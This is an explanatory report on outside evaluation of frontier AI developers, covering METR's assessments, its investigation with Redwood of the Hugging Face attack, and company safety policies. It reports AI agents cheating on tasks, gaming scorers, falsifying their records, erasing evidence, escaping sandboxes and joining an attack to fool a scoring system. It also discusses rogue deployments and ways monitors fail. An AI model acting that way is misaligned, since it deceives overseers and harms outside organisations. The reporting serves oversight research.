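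To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Every auditor would work under the same standard terms, so that a company could not choose an auditor for its lenient terms. By contrast, each of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilots has a different agreement. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. However, the rules would also restrict those organisations, and similar rules are common in financial auditing.

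Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous access for embedded evaluators and detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for its response, publish a list of the recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to government. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to this so far. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of it, mainly because they are temporary and OpenAI controls whom the assessors can talk to.

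### Is voluntary access worth having?

The case for accepting imperfect terms is that the alternative is usually no access. No law forced OpenAI to admit four credible assessors, so thezvi welcomed the agreements, but concluded that they broke Altman's promise. Outsiders have already found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring that the companies had missed. The terms have also improved quickly. METR had no right to disclose anything in 2023, and three years later Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. Each improvement gives the next evaluator a precedent to cite and legislators a working example if they decide to make access compulsory.

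Critics reply that the company still holds the power, since it chooses the evaluator, the question and the length of the visit, and can decline to renew. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. The arrangement could also give false reassurance. METR had to explain publicly that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and a team with desks inside the company looks much more like an auditor than METR did then.

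The critics are right that developers hold the power, and the best evidence is METR and Redwood's own account of drafting the Hugging Face report. That doesn't mean evaluators should refuse to work with developers. A narrow study can still produce trustworthy findings about its subject if the evaluator can publish without approval and describe what it was unable to see. If the developer sets a narrow question and also approves the answer, as in Anthropic's first tier, the work may help the company fix problems, but the public has little reason to rely on it. An evaluator that accepts such terms should say so prominently in its report, and should decide beforehand how the terms must improve for it to continue.

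The case for voluntary access will be considerably stronger if OpenAI agrees to METR's broader monitoring assessment and invites Transluce back in 2027 after critical reports. If critical assessors lose their access while more accommodating ones keep it, evaluators will have good reason to put their effort into winning a legal right of access instead.

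## Carrying out an assessment and reading its results

Once an evaluator has agreed terms of access, it needs an assessment that suits its question. METR has published four kinds of assessment, and people can easily mistake a reassuring result from one kind for an answer to the question another kind addresses.

| Kind of assessment | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test before a model's release | What can this model do with these tools and this much computing power? | Whether the developer uses it safely inside the company |
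| Review of the developer's risk report | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | What the developer did not disclose |
| Periodic assessment of a whole company | How much harm could the company's internal AI agents do at present? | How the answer changes as models improve |
| Investigation after an incident | What did the models do, and why? | How likely other incidents are |

A model might do nothing alarming in pre-release tests while its developer runs it internally with poor monitoring. A developer might also give weak arguments for a conclusion that happens to be true.

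### Evaluations, assessments and audits

The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as one particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. An assessment may also draw on documents and interviews. People often use the two terms, and "audit", interchangeably.

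An audit demands more, because the auditor checks a company against criteria set in advance, has a right to the necessary evidence, and reports to people who have to act on the result. When METR said it had not audited GPT-4 and Claude, it added that it did not need to become an auditor. Its priority was the science of evaluations, and it hoped to design tests that governments, companies or other outsiders could run. Its later assessments have gone much deeper, but they are still not audits in this sense, because developers take part voluntarily and can disregard the findings.

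### What a score before release means

A test score describes a model working in a particular setup. OpenAI's playbook therefore advises evaluators to state which claim a test supports: that a model has some ability, that its safeguards withstand an attack, or that it outperforms another model under equal conditions. To test for an ability, evaluators should give the model the best tools available and a large token budget. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

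Cheating, by contrast, can inflate a score. METR first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of its successful attempts. Without those attempts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported an estimated horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

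When an agent cheats on a task, assessors can count the attempt as a failure or a success, and neither rule is obviously right. Counting it as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. The cheating may also matter more than the score under either rule, and a reader who sees only a figure such as "11 hours" will miss it.

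Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control version. The result is reassuring about the model's behaviour in that test, but much less so about its behaviour when it does not suspect it is being tested.

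OpenAI's advice is sound, though it comes from a company whose models these evaluators test, and it does not cover how outsiders should test for misalignment. Better tests could still come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, since its developer may already be using it.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

Some developers publish reports arguing that a particular risk from their models is low. An outside reviewer's job is to check whether the argument holds. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), for example, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with one review by its own staff and another by METR, which had seen both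 redacted and unredacted drafts.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its staff's use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

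METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Citing this review as METR's endorsement of the report therefore omits the review's main finding.

Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR expected the public report to include them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered the planned changes and still found the case inadequate. In March, METR had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected the public text to become similar to the later one. Both reviews are evidence that a company will revise its report while an outsider is examining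 it, although METR described the public changes as expected, not completed.

The criticism about partial automation soon looked important. METR's later study inside Anthropic, published in November, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that the result had surprised METR's team. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking her view.

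METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summed up one of these reviews as questioning the method but affirming that risk was low, much as in May. If the reviewer accepts the conclusion each time, the company has little reason to fix the argument quickly.

### Inside the Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first assessment of several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The work went in five steps:

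1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
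5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it, but they had no right to approve it.

METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covered the harmful actions the agents could take. According to METR's progress report, the evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where software could easily check the results, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions.

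To assess motive, METR looked at whether agents might attempt harmful actions. It collected real incidents, including some that companies had reported privately, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to complete the work or appear to complete it. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use certain software, then inserted code to erase the evidence. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

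Opportunity depended on whether the companies' safeguards would stop an attempt. The best models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitoring systems could read their reasoning, and those systems had caught many real cases of bad behaviour. However, METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring when it tested it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made one highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. This conclusion applies to four companies in one month of early 2026, and METR predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

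This kind of assessment has an advantage over testing one model at its release. METR could assess the model's abilities together with the company's actual monitoring, and could repeat the assessment on a schedule instead of waiting for a launch.

### Whether the report's weaknesses undermine it

METR itself listed the pilot's weaknesses. A company could have withdrawn without public notice at any point before approving the release of its information. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note to readers. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

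The right to leave silently matters most to anyone who wants to apply the conclusion to the whole industry. If a fifth company had joined, seen an alarming draft and left, the remaining four would give too favourable a picture of the industry, and readers would not know. Even if no company left, the right to do so could have made METR more cautious in its private reports, to keep everyone in. But the right to leave does not change what METR learned about the four companies that stayed.

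The redactions and omissions would mostly have made the public report milder, so readers have little reason to doubt its more alarming part, that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. METR stated this even after the companies had removed details. The reassuring part is easier to doubt. METR saw the redacted material before it formed its view, so the redactions mainly limit what readers can check. A more serious danger is that a company had evidence of an agent hiding its actions unusually well but never showed it to METR, and the process would not reliably have exposed this.

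On balance, the conclusion stands as the judgement of well-informed outsiders who saw much more than the public did. It does not prove that the companies had their agents under control, and METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 28 METR published its view of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions agreed for the investigation. Six closely resembled METR's own questions, such as what the agents did, what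 reasons they gave and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They also could not study the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

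Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They used about $400,000 worth of free model access for their analysis. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

During their second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that had written it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simpler and more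 transparent search. When the investigators repeated the check on the enlarged set, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in it.

The extra material changed the findings. After the first visit, the investigators had written that they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not learn until the third visit how the agents had organised large joint projects, and that some had falsified parts of their own records. Cotra told The New York Times, in a report that The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the investigators' view had "changed in big ways" over the six days. The investigators would have had a much weaker account to publish if OpenAI had ended the work after two days, as it first planned.

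METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's much shorter one. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, largely to help the group.

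thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and lacked self-reflection, while the outside report was far more revealing. OpenAI did cover the whole two months, including events that METR and Redwood could not examine.

The outside investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of their analysis because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The model made errors and tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it. This weakness probably affects their main counts less than their anecdotes about individual agents, many of which they could not check by hand.

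Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considered the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure more useful for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. That is a fair criticism of the terms OpenAI set. Although the report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, it provides almost no evidence about whether something similar could happen again.

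The attack is also a rough check on the Frontier Risk Report, though the main model involved was newer than those METR had assessed. OpenAI's technical report records that a security alert on June 27 led staff to the agents' message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on July 19, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack within about a day. This fits METR's judgement that agents could not hide from an active investigation, but it also shows that this reassurance depends on someone taking the first signs seriously enough to investigate.

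By October METR was also examining incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the changes the company made that summer. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. After an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes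 that the alert was false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

It is hard to credit METR and Redwood with many of these changes. OpenAI wrote that the two organisations' assessment "informed its own analysis" but attributed no particular change to it. Most of the changes concern safeguards and incident response, which the investigators had agreed not to assess. OpenAI also had help from the security company CrowdStrike, and the attack itself gave OpenAI ample reason to act.

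Their effect on what OpenAI and the public know is much clearer. OpenAI assembled the fuller set of transcripts after the investigators showed that the earlier set was incomplete. The dates and successive drafts support that sequence. The public also received a detailed account of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI's own report did not provide.

### Which recommendations developers accept

METR's work on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and retrain, left the best record of a developer responding to advice. Before release, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain the model to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Its record of what OpenAI implemented gives these totals:

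| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted nine, which matches METR's total if that total includes one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. OpenAI made real changes, such as adding training data closer to an important biology test and rerunning all its models on a corrected version of that test. But it had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, so a fairly high acceptance rate is unsurprising.

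OpenAI did not fully accept the urgent recommendation that would have constrained it most. METR wanted clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities counted as "High" risk under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model came close to a threshold, or whether OpenAI moved it. OpenAI also required METR to delete a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of its research paper.

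OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release gpt-oss at all. Neither METR nor the developers have said that any of the assessments described here delayed or cancelled a release. The documented effects are on experiments, datasets and the wording of reports. Developers have been more willing to improve a test than to commit publicly to what a bad result would mean.

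## Designing the safety policies that developers adopt

A frontier safety policy is meant to settle in advance what a developer will do about a bad test result. The idea came largely from ARC Evals, the project inside the Alignment Research Center that became METR. A dozen companies have since published such policies, though the first company to adopt the idea has abandoned its most demanding part. California and the European Union have written parts of the idea into their rules.

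### How a threshold works

ARC Evals called its version a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means building ever more capable models. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it defined this as a statement of which AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when continuing would be too dangerous. The developer takes four steps:

1. It names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
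2. It sets a threshold, the level of that capability at which its present safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It tests its models often enough to notice when one is getting close.
4. It commits to having stronger safeguards ready by then, or to halting deployment or development until it does.

In ARC Evals' example, a developer that could not stop users from getting a model's help with a bioweapon would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, it would have to stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved. ARC Evals hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found dangerous abilities.

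Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include security measures against theft and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan users' prompts and the model's answers for dangerous material.

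Anthropic first used these protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in trials the model had helped novices with bioweapons tasks significantly more than Google search or earlier models did. Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 standard because it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a developer that writes its own requirements can relax them just before it has to meet them.

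### From ARC Evals to Anthropic

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, a week before ARC Evals publicly described the idea, but in its announcement Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky also describes developing and pitching the idea with METR in 2023, when he worked at Open Philanthropy.

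The wording of the policies also suggests that ARC Evals influenced them. ARC Evals studied what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic's early policy had a threshold for this ability, and the AI coding company Magic later used the same phrase in its policy. The term is so unusual that both companies probably drew on ARC Evals' work, directly or through someone else. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing.

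It is less clear what Anthropic would have done without ARC Evals. The company would probably have published some kind of safety plan, because it already worried about catastrophic risks and hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers would compete on safety. It also had reason to expect regulation, because in Karnofsky's view the prospects for strict rules were close to their peak in 2023. Personal ties may have helped too. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. A non-profit without such connections might have struggled to get the same idea adopted.

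The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky credits it with making the classifiers a priority for researchers and with getting teams across the company to cooperate on a goal that businesses rarely rank so high. This is an insider's account, but it describes a specific mechanism. Commenters on his post disagreed about how much protection resulted. One guessed that a determined attacker could get past any model's safeguards in about 10 hours. Another, who had tested Anthropic's safeguards, replied that bypassing the biological filters took about 40 hours and that the exploit they found no longer works.

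### Seoul and the twelve policies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety policies by the time governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies agreed to test their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more joined later.

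Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

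Nine of the twelve policies appeared after the Seoul summit, so a public promise to governments probably explains their timing better than anything METR did. Companies also had a commercial reason not to be the only large developer without a policy. METR's influence is easier to see in the policies' content, since the later ones mostly follow the pattern that ARC Evals and Anthropic set out in 2023. METR has also continued to help companies develop their policies.

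METR's comparison counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
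| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company promised safeguards, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Only six policies had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

The counts do not measure how strong each element is. xAI's policy, for example, outlines thresholds that the company "may utilize", and Cohere's focuses more on malware and illegal discrimination than on catastrophes. METR cautions that listing a policy is not an endorsement. That neutrality is convenient for METR, which also advises the companies, and it leaves others to grade the policies.

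### What became law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks whether a model has reached them. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, with at least one tier higher than any the model has reached, so that they also plan for risks the model does not yet pose.

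Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the companies' policies served as a foundation for these rules and for New York's RAISE Act (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) makes a similar claim. The resemblance is strong, but it does not show that METR influenced the drafters directly, because by 2025 they could have borrowed from a dozen policies or from the Seoul commitments. It is much more plausible that ARC Evals influenced the companies, whose policies then influenced the law.

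Companies' interests help explain which parts of the idea became law. A duty to publish a safety policy is a small burden for a developer that already has one. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and found it much easier to require what developers already did. He did not think any government had come close to requiring a pause or particular demanding safeguards. The parts that became law may turn out weak or strong in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

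### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with two lists. The first covers measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections. The second covers recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but does not promise to follow alone. Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model is now on the second list.

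Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither situation includes a close race in which some developers are careless, which is the case that worried critics most.

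Anthropic and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave four main reasons:

- **Competition.** If Anthropic paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
- **Unclear tests.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before they finished.
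- **Unachievable safeguards.** The highest level of security described by the research organisation RAND is "currently not possible", and would probably require help from national security agencies.
- **Bad incentives.** Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed might force a very costly pause, which put pressure on them to find that it had not been.

The second reason undermines the original design most, because a commitment triggered by a threshold needs a test that can detect when a model crosses it. Anthropic's later revisions support this reason. In October 2024, the company added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It has revised that threshold four times since, most recently in July 2026, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

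City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* pointed out that the change came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. However, Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year earlier. If so, the dispute is unlikely to have been the main cause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced risk reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. Karnofsky argues that ambitious but achievable targets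 like this motivate staff better than impossible ones.

### What the critics and METR said

Much of the criticism concerned trust. The commenter who doubted the safeguards also wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and had presented it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should enforce. The policy had always contained an escape clause. At first this covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe, but in 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover competitors without equivalent safeguards. Few outsiders seem to have understood that the commitment was conditional, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also treated the change as a question of whether Anthropic had broken its promises.

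In 2023, ARC Evals suggested an escape clause that would let a developer go ahead because of its competitors, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy before it believed its models posed a high risk. Karnofsky now thinks ARC Evals' clause wrongly assumed that the danger would become obvious early enough for such a warning to persuade anyone.

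Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted much of it. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their policies without becoming more transparent. But they had never thought a pause likely, and preferred Anthropic to be honest about this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also said that if competition prevents any company from acting alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. That seems right, and whether Anthropic does so is a fairer test of its sincerity than whether it kept a promise it now considers unwise.

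Beth Barnes of METR commented under Karnofsky's post that METR aims "to explain not persuade", and acknowledged that she might have emphasised conditional commitments more in the past. METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's new risk reports. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Since April 2026 it has also required outside review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic must consult about changes to the policy, requests it. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require outside review, but that it was already running pilots.

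In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its policy after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The version in METR's comparison required safeguards for any model that reached a critical threshold, even during development. OpenAI was also adding monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20 percent. The threshold may therefore have prompted expensive precautions, but rewriting the rules as a model approaches the limit invites suspicion about where the new limit will be.

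### Did voluntary policies delay regulation?

Some critics opposed these policies from the start. *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*, a LessWrong overview, records the objection that they reduce the pressure for regulation and leave worried outsiders to prove that AI is dangerous, in exchange for little more than a promise. ARC Evals edited its original post in October 2023 after readers complained that it might seem to offer the policies as a good substitute for regulation. In the edited version, ARC Evals says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient and presents them partly as a way to test rules that governments could later adopt.

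Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that responsible scaling policies were concrete and a necessary first step, whereas campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy to offer. Paul Christiano, who designed much of the idea behind these policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a long, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly more than the policies would, but that governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger.

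The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments under Karnofsky's post. The same commenter wrote that "if-then commitments are dead", and estimated that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone into promoting them and building the tests they needed. The commenter thought the field should have spent those years asking governments for direct limits, such as legal liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. Karnofsky replied that testing had attracted people before anyone proposed these policies, and that he had seen almost no political appetite for slowing AI down. The 60 percent figure is one person's impression, but researchers who design thresholds do have less time to lobby for laws.

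There is better evidence that the policies supplied some of the law's text than that they delayed regulation. To show delay, critics would need a case in which legislators shelved a stricter bill because companies had already made promises. But legislators mostly copied the duty to have a policy and left the policy's content to the company. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment after SB 53 passed, and it meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document.

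Developers are still trying to set the rules themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. If legislators later write the body's standards into law, as they did with the companies' policies, developers will again have chosen much of what the law requires of them.

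## Grading companies and pressing them in public

METR lists what developers' safety policies contain without judging them. Ratings organisations publish grades or scores, hoping that companies will improve to avoid coming last. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. When one company scores well on a safety measure, it is also harder for rivals to claim that the measure is impractical. Other organisations put pressure on companies without grading them, through open letters, statements and appeals to the public.

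### How the AI Safety Index works

Staff at the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies and 37 indicators for the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). They sorted the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators range from scores on safety benchmarks to protection for whistleblowers.

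Staff gathered evidence on each indicator from company documents, test results and press reports up to June 3, 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters that are rarely public. This year's survey asked about outside evaluators' financial and governance ties to each company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They applied an absolute standard, so every company could in principle have failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

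Anthropic's result shows the arithmetic. Its domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which convert to points on the American university scale:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, a C+. This is slightly higher than an average of the letter grades because the institute averages the underlying scores, which it appears to round down when assigning letters.

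Existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, counts for only a sixth of the total, the same as information sharing. If it counted for half and the other domains shared the rest equally, the same domain grades would give Anthropic 2.05 (C), OpenAI 1.78 (C-) and Google DeepMind 1.57 (D+). All three would score lower but stay in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than their grades.

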